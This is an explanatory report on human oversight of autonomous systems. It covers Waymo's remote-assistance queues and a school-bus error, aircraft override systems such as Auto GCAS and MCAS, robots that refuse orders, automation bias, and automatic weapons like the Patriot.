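Suppose 800 cars each need an answer after every two minutes of driving, and all 70 agents serve only them. At 30 seconds per answer, the agents can give 140 answers a minute, but the cars would send 400 requests a minute if they never had to wait. The queue grows until the average car waits about 3.7 minutes for its answer. These figures are invented because Waymo has not published the real request rate, but they illustrate how a cautious rule can turn a routine check into a long stop.

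Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which notes that delays can spiral when requests exceed the agents' capacity. An agent may need to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case. A hundred cars waiting at junctions can block a district, even if each car's wait seems minor on its own.

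### What Waymo changed

Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. According to SFCTA, the company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

The regional marking is probably the most useful change because it makes the cars send fewer requests. In the invented example, if each car needed an answer only every 20 minutes, the cars would send at most 40 requests a minute, well within the agents' capacity. The marking also gives the cars more decision authority when people are too busy to exercise it.

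This is safe only if the cars judge dark junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging but not conclusive, because Waymo does not say how many of them followed a confirmation. In the worst congestion, police officers were directing traffic by hand, and it is wrong for a car to treat a junction as a four-way stop when an officer is directing traffic there.

The alert may help the company act sooner, for example by parking cars before they reach the dark junctions. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Zoox describes a similar precaution in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Removing cars from service is likely to work better than finding more agents, since a company may have only minutes to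 respond and agents need training.

Neither change would have done much to help the dispatcher who was on hold for 53 minutes. Emergency workers need a line with its own staff, separate from the overworked staff who help the cars. Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in emergencies. The company did not say when it would have more capacity.

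### The missing intervention rates

At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops, but maintained that it still had the right to keep such data confidential. At the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

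The seven companies that refused to tell Markey how often people intervene in normal operation gave different reasons:

- Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also said that the raw number of requests was not material, because the cars settle most questions before an agent answers.
- May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that, without a standard measure, comparisons between companies could mislead.
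- Nuro argued that publishing such details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- Tesla left out the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets.
- Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.

Motional described how the mix of its requests had changed, and Zoox explained when its cars ask, but neither gave a rate.

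May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because a company whose cars ask for help whenever there is slight doubt would look worse than one whose cars guess. Markey's office treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim, but it may also be a sign of caution. A regulator could solve much of this problem by defining what counts as an intervention, as California did for long stops. Publishing the number of requests in which a person's advice changed what the car did would answer Waymo's objection about raw requests just as simply. Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which this happened.

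The commercial argument is harder to judge from outside. A detailed breakdown by city and software version could well help a competitor, but a single national figure published some months late would reveal much less. Waymo has already said that its request rate per mile has fallen. Its letter lists the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but also gives the number of agents and the size of the fleet, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

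Even an accurate yearly average would not show whether a fleet has enough staff, because one bad evening barely changes it. To judge the risk of another blackout, a city would need the number of requests in the busiest hour, the longest reply times and the number of cars on the road.

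## When may a robot overrule or refuse its operator?

If a robot detects that its operator is steering it towards a crash, it can take control without permission (an override) or decline to carry out a command (a refusal). Aircraft makers have the longest experience with overrides. One of their systems has saved at least a dozen lives, and another contributed to 346 deaths.

### The argument for override

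The argument has five premises:

1. Serious harm is imminent.
2. The machine's estimate of the danger is reliable.
3. The person cannot respond in time.
4. The intervention is brief.
5. Control then returns to the person.

Part of this can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real when the machine intervenes, *m* the chance that the machine then prevents a crash, *p* the chance that the person would have prevented it, and *c* the chance that a needless intervention causes one. Override prevents more crashes than it causes if

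*q* · (*m* − *p*) > (1 − *q*) · *c*

Suppose the machine would succeed 95% of the time and the person 5%. If 90% of interventions respond to a real danger, the left side is 0.81 and the right side cannot exceed 0.1, so overriding is worthwhile even if every needless intervention causes a crash. If only 1% respond to a real danger, the left side falls to 0.009, and overriding is worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.9% of needless interventions cause a crash.

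The formula doesn't include the last two premises. They limit how much authority the person loses, which matters even when the machine is right.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters satisfies the premises better than any other system in service. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). His aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor told him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the software rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

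The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of ground heights. When a crash looks likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe course.

A simplified calculation shows how late it can wait. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed loses a height of

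(*v*² / *g*) · ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

where *v* is the speed, γ the dive angle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of *g*. A fighter diving at 45° and 250 m/s loses about 450 m in a 5 g pull. If it needs one second to roll upright first, it falls another 177 m, so the software must act by about 630 m above level ground, 3.5 s before impact. With a gentle 2 g pull, it would have to act about 10 s before impact, when a healthy pilot might still be planning to pull out.

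Auto GCAS can't check whether the pilot is conscious. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes over only once the aircraft has passed the point where a pilot could react, on the reasoning that a conscious, oriented pilot would have acted by then. The need for a violent manoeuvre therefore helps to establish that the pilot can't respond.

The system's designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority:

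1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without unwanted interventions.
3. Prevent collisions.

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, gives two reasons for ranking collision prevention last. If the software can't verify its readings of the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. Pilots also turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, so it can no longer protect them.

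Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that the pilot can also override the system, which the company developed with the Air Force and NASA. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the company's Israeli chief executive says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the company's latest count. When the count was four, the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high number, but because the system waits so long to intervene, there is little doubt that most of these aircraft would have crashed without it.

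Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 550. The US Air Force Research Laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

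Engineers had a working version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system by the early 1990s, but the Air Force didn't field it until 2014. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, found that the earlier accident analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too late or was incapacitated. Pilots probably died because of the delay, so withholding control from a machine is not necessarily the cautious choice.

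The US Navy's Super Hornets already warn pilots about terrain, but The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes the Navy as saying that an automatic ground collision avoidance system could have prevented "multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps". The Navy will now begin installing one, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

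### When the machine intervenes for nothing

The case is less clear for small civilian aircraft, whose autopilots usually pull less than 2 g and so have to act earlier. But slow aircraft can turn away from a hillside instead of climbing over it. At 60 m/s and a 30° bank, an aircraft turns with a radius of about 640 m, whereas a fighter at 250 m/s and the same bank would need a radius of 11 km. The open-source design therefore chooses between a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

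LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose how American regulators could approve such a system. They distinguish between nuisance and erroneous activations. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but pulls up too early or unnecessarily. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a wrong height in the terrain map. They would allow failures at the following rates.

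| Failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising over mountains | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| The system tries to avoid the ground and fails | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| An erroneous activation puts a safe aircraft at risk of a crash | 1 per 10,000 flight hours near airports, 1 per 100,000 en route |

They also use a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the system is used divided by the risk when it is not. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system. With it, 20 of them still crash, and so do 5 others that would have been safe without it. The ratio is 25/100, or 0.25, and any value below 1 means fewer crashes overall.

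A ratio below 1 is too weak a standard by itself. If the system failed to save 20 aircraft and crashed 60 safe ones, the ratio would be 0.8, but few passengers would accept such a system. The people it killed would mostly be different from those it saved, and they would have landed safely without it. LeClair and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit for creating a danger than for failing to remove one. They also argue that the system should succeed more often than an average pilot would in the time left.

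Such low rates are hard to prove. LeClair and colleagues' test aircraft flew 61.3 hours on 53 flights and avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Even a perfect record over 61 hours would only rule out failure rates above about one in 20 hours. The researchers therefore also want many simulated flights.

They also require a disconnect that lets the pilot resume manual control immediately. In clear daylight, a pilot will usually see that a sudden climb is a mistake, but in cloud the pilot has to compare several instruments first and may lose much of the remaining safety margin while doing so.

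### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle to the airflow. Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed those limits on purpose.

| Limit | Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, normal mode | Boeing 777 and 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The aircraft will not roll beyond 67° | Beyond about 35° the control wheel resists, but the pilot can keep turning it |
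| Stall | With the stick fully back, the software holds the aircraft just short of a stall | The control column becomes heavier near a stall, but the pilot can keep pulling |
| Pull-up strength | 2.5 g with the flaps in | No comparable hard limit |

A hard limit helps in an emergency. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling, while a Boeing pilot has to find the limit by feel. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB credited the captain's early decision to start the auxiliary power unit, partly because the unit kept the stall protection working.

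People often cite China Airlines Flight 006 in favor of the soft limit. In 1985 its crew lost control of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific and recovered from the dive with a pull of about 5 g, roughly twice what the aircraft was designed for. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed safely. An Airbus would not have let the crew pull that hard, but its bank limit might also have prevented the dive, which weakens the case as evidence.

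A hard limit is most dangerous when the software has wrong data. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched its nose down without a command, injuring at least 119 people. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. Australia's accident investigators found that one of three data units had sent short bursts of false readings for the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The flight computers compared readings from all three units, but their filter could not handle two bursts 1.2 s apart.

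Smaller aircraft can have a similar problem. LeClair and colleagues describe how ice blocking the airspeed probe can cause stall-protection software to push the nose down. They consider this much more likely than a dangerous mistake by a ground-avoidance system.

A soft limit seems better when the pilot has time to recognise that the software is wrong, and a hard limit when the pilot has to react instantly. But designers have to choose before they know which emergency the aircraft will face. Accident records can't show which kind of limit is better, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways.

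### MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the airflow seemed too high. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s near a stall. Although Boeing did not intend MCAS to overrule pilots, it did so when a sensor was faulty.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT, 2019) found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor read 21° too high. This triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds later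 if the reading was still too high. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough.

None of the assumptions that would justify an override was true. The aircraft was not close to a stall, the estimate came from one faulty sensor, and the pilots were awake and responding. Each intervention was brief, but they kept recurring, and the pilots regained control for only a few seconds at a time.

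Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a malfunction. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB found that the company had tested unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause them. The test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the speed and altitude warnings that the Lion Air crew faced. According to the 2020 report of the US House transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

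Pilots could switch off the tail's electric motor. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, a different crew had done this on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and reached their destination. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also switched it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by using the electric trim properly and reducing thrust.

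Both explanations may be right, and Boeing's design is hard to defend either way. A cancel switch is adequate only if an ordinary crew, while dealing with other alarms, can find it and keep the aircraft under control afterwards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. Boeing could easily have made these changes before the crashes. LeClair and colleagues conclude that a designer must count the collisions a safety system could cause as well as those it prevents.

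### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. If the pilot is incapacitated, it flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button. According to The Air Current, it also starts by itself in some cases, such as after sustained use of a mode that makes the aircraft descend when cabin pressure is low.

AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports the first emergency use of Autoland, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to *Flying*, the operator's chief executive said that Autoland activated on its own. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

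Automated messages from the aircraft indicated that the crew was incapacitated, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that this was wrong. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) quotes the company that managed the aircraft as saying that the pilots "consciously elected" to leave the system in control. This implies that they could have taken over, and Garmin designed Autoland so that a pilot can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button. Because the account comes from the company, it is not independent evidence of the pilots' condition.

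The premise that the person could not respond was false here, and Autoland kept control until the aircraft was on the ground. The intervention still seems acceptable, because the crew had time to consider it and could have stopped it. Letting it continue was also sensible, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement before people notice it. This makes the cancel button less reassuring, since a pilot who feels well enough to cancel Autoland may be mistaken.

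### Refusing an order

Refusing an order is usually less drastic than taking control, because it leaves things as they are. Under Murphy and Woods's second law, a robot's response depends on the person's role, so it may refuse an order from a bystander that it would accept from an incident commander.

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, turned this into a procedure in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015). Before accepting a command, their robot checks five conditions:

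1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. Role: does this person's role oblige the robot to obey?
5. Permissibility: would doing it break a rule, such as one against causing harm?

The robot can then state which condition failed, to help the person decide what to do next. In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot on a table refused to walk forward because nothing would support it beyond the edge. The experimenter promised to catch it, and the robot walked. In another, it refused to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker had no authority to order that.

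The table demonstration shows that a refusal can be provisional, since the person supplied a fact that the robot lacked. But the robot could not tell whether the promise was sincere, and someone who wanted to break the robot could have made the same promise. A robot would need stronger evidence before it accepted a similar assurance that nobody was standing behind a door.

The permissibility check also depends on the robot's understanding of the scene. Murphy warned in *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* that programs that assume a complete model of the world work only where the options are limited. A rescue robot that has mistaken a coat for a person may refuse a good order. Asking for confirmation is therefore usually safer than refusing outright, unless the movement could injure somebody and there is no time to check.

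Suppose an operator orders a rescue robot to carry an air hose to a survivor trapped under a slab that is about to collapse. The robot will probably be destroyed. Under both Asimov's laws and Murphy and Woods's, the rescue should take priority over the robot's self-protection. If the robot's sensors show that the slab has started to move, it should report this in case the operator has missed it. If the operator confirms the order, the robot should go.

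The answer changes if the falling slab would crush the survivor, because the robot then has a reason to object that has nothing to do with its own survival. But the commander may know that the survivor is further back, so the robot should normally obey once someone with the right authority has heard the objection and confirmed the order.

Operators have good reasons to sacrifice machines even when nobody is in danger. In September 2017 NASA sent its Cassini probe to burn up in Saturn's atmosphere so that it could not later crash into a moon that might support life. If Cassini had been built to refuse commands that would destroy it, the plan would have failed.

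### Must a person always be able to take control?

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher on aviation automation, argued that pilots must remain in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for the flight. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and an override they believed safe may prove fatal. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software strongly supports this view.

The unconscious F-16 pilot is a difficult case because the pilot cannot command anything. The best reply is that a right to take control does not require the machine to wait for permission. The pilot can authorise the system before the flight and cancel it during the recovery, as Auto GCAS already allows. The cancel switch does no harm if the pilot is unconscious, because nobody will press it, and a pilot alert enough to use it can probably respond after all.

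This reply is weaker when the pilot is awake but disoriented. A pilot who believes the aircraft is upright when it is upside down may cancel the manoeuvre that would save them. Auto GCAS is supposed to protect such pilots too, so designers have to decide whether mistaken cancellations or mistaken interventions are likely to kill more people. No published figures seem to compare the two for any aircraft.

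Malicious operators pose an even harder problem. In March 2015 the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. A ground-avoidance system might have stopped him if no pilot could switch it off, but an honest crew would then be unable to override it when a sensor failed. Both such crimes and sensor faults that defeat a well-designed system are rare, and comparing the risks depends on failure rates that nobody knows accurately.

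For now, a cancel control seems the better choice on aircraft with a crew, as long as it requires a separate, deliberate action. A frightened pilot who moves the stick the wrong way should not switch off the protection by accident.

A remote operator can usually only undo a reflex stop after it happens, because a cancel signal would arrive too late. Where even a brief stop would be dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, the operator has to switch off the reflex before the robot gets there.

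## What does human oversight add, and what does it cost?

A cancel button gives a person the last word, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will improve the decision. Designers have four main reasons for involving someone:

- Context: an operator may know that the fire brigade has closed a street, or that an earlier operation has moved a patient's organs.
- Error correction: an operator may see that the robot has taken a shadow for a hole.
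- Legitimacy: if a rescue robot can reach only one of two trapped people, someone with recognised authority should choose, even if software estimates their chances of survival more accurately.
- Accountability: after a bad outcome, people want an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise.

Human oversight can add context and correct errors, but these practical benefits disappear when the person knows no more than the robot. It can also provide legitimacy and accountability, which don't depend on who is more accurate. These may require a person's involvement only before the robot acts, for example when an incident commander rules that children come first.

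Delay is the most visible drawback of human oversight. When a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, no remote assistant moved it, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Oversight is also tiring. In the letters that Aurora and six other companies sent to Senator Markey, Aurora says its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla describes about 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies them for mistakes, which gives them reason to be careful but also to hurry. A tired or hurried person may approve whatever the robot proposes, and this is hard to detect afterwards because careless and careful approvals look the same in the log.

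People also add errors of their own. Suppose a robot decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those mistakes, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *w* of the robot's good decisions. Review reduces errors only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *w*

With *c* at 60% and *w* at 2%, review cuts the error rate of a robot that is wrong 20% of the time to 9.6%. If the robot is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.4%. Review breaks even when the robot is wrong about 3.2% of the time. As robots improve, it therefore makes more sense for people to review only the doubtful cases than to check everything. However, the formula treats all errors as equally bad, while preventing one death may justify many needless stops.

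### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a robotaxi that referred an uncertain case to a person on 12 January 2026 and received the wrong answer. At about 7:55 am, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The robotaxi, an empty Waymo car coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then drove past it.

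A Waymo car in Texas stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. There was no crash, but Texas law required the car to remain stopped, which it had done until it received the assistant's answer.

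The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. The wording may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered whether the assistant held a US driving licence, but the assistant worked in Michigan, and the staff without US licences work in the Philippines. The office also suspected a slow link, but that is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove on.

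The companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice doesn't quite cover this case. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, and the way past the bus may well have been clear. But the assistant in Austin made a factual claim instead of suggesting a path. Software can reject a false claim only if it has good evidence of its own, and a car with that evidence often wouldn't need help.

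It could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high when children are boarding. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the answers of two people looking at the same poor image are not independent. But waiting a little longer for a school bus does almost no harm, so a car that has already stopped for one should need more than a single "No" before it moves.

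Waymo's software had made the same mistake in the autumn, without human input. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by mid-November 2025, before the human error in January. Nobody outside the company knows how many errors its assistants have prevented, because correct answers aren't investigated.

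Human drivers are not a high standard either. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that people committed the vast majority of the thousands of similar violations in Austin that school year. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief claims that its cars do better than people around school buses. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they are perhaps ten times worse, based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. To settle the disagreement, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encounter in Austin.

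School Bus Fleet's headline is too strong, because the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not determined a probable cause. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so it may not end until early 2027. On 9 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March.

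### Automation bias

In Austin a machine accepted a person's mistake. Psychologists have more often studied the reverse, automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The volunteers knew they were in a study, so some may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot.

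Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had the same instruments and no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

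Recent experiments have found lower rates of people following incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public did so in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which are the greater danger for someone supervising a robot that seldom asks for help.

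Pathology researchers isolate the effect by counting the cases in which an expert changes a correct judgement after wrong advice from software, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found a rate of 7% among 28 experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts were still more accurate with the software than without it.

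Automation bias seems to come partly from people saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine relied on paid online participants who had no stake in the result. This is somewhat reassuring about remote assistants, who are trained for the job, but they may also save effort when they answer the same question repeatedly.

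*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews two remedies for over-reliance. People rely less on a machine if they have to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when the machine's answer is easy to check, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. A remote assistant could therefore look at the video before seeing the car's assessment. This would add a few seconds, which is usually acceptable when the car is stopped.

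### Do a person and a machine together do better than either alone?

Whether human oversight helps or harms a robot's work depends on what the person knows. Human answers helped KnowNo, the system that asks which bowl to use, because the person knew which one was wanted and the robot could not have learned this from any sensor. In the disaster simulations that Schurr and colleagues describe, human advice sometimes did harm because people could not see what each robot faced.

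Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI system, adding the system improved their results by 0.46. When the system was better, adding people lowered its results by 0.54, probably because they could not tell when to defer to it. Few of these experiments involved robots, and most of the systems dated from before 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current robots.

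Later medical work suggests that it matters how judgements are combined. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) merged diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. The merged lists were more accurate than those of the physicians or the models alone, largely because the two groups made different mistakes. The physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, so automation bias could not affect them.

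In a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) used software to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Most scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores went to two. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. A robotics company could likewise send routine questions to one assistant and have two people answer any question where a mistake might injure someone.

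### When the person has only seconds

Both medical studies gave people time to think. With only a few seconds, much less of the benefit remains.

| Reason for oversight | What remains with only seconds |
|---|---|
| Context | Some, if the person is already watching or the question is very simple |
| Error correction | Little, unless the mistake is obvious at a glance |
| Legitimacy | The choices that someone made in advance, such as which harm to avoid first |
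| Accountability | A name in the log, but the person may have had no real chance to decide |

An accident eleven days after the school-bus event shows a better division of labour between car and remote assistant. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* quotes the company as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The girl reported minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later had the car move to the kerb. No assistant could have reacted fast enough to brake, but calling for help did not require that speed.

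The most useful oversight may happen days or weeks in advance. Shepardson also reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. The district knew the local risk and had enough time, but it had no authority over the cars.

### Weapons

In war, all four reasons for oversight apply, but there may be too little time for it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can recommend targets to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

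On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radar. The British inquiry found that the Patriot operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

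On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander had told the crew to make the launchers ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Both shootdowns followed from the software's wrong classification, although a person had approved the shot at the Tornado and nobody had ordered the one at the F/A-18.

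The Defense Science Board's 2005 review concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, however, the system engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. It shot down two of those aircraft, or about 1 per 20,000 missions, which was far too high a rate with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, argued that more control would achieve little unless training also taught operators to recognise when the system was wrong.

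One argument for letting defensive weapons fire without human approval is that a person may be too slow. A missile skimming the sea at 700 m/s may cross a ship's radar horizon about 25 km away, which leaves 36 seconds before impact, and several may arrive together. Requiring a person to approve each shot could get everyone on board killed. Navies have accepted this argument for decades, and they use automatic guns such as the American Phalanx to protect ships from missiles at close range.

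Supporters also point out that frightened people misread good data. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, but the ship's system had recorded it climbing. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire in doubtful cases where a soldier might shoot in self-defence. A weapon that needs approval for each attack may also be useless where jamming cuts the radio link.

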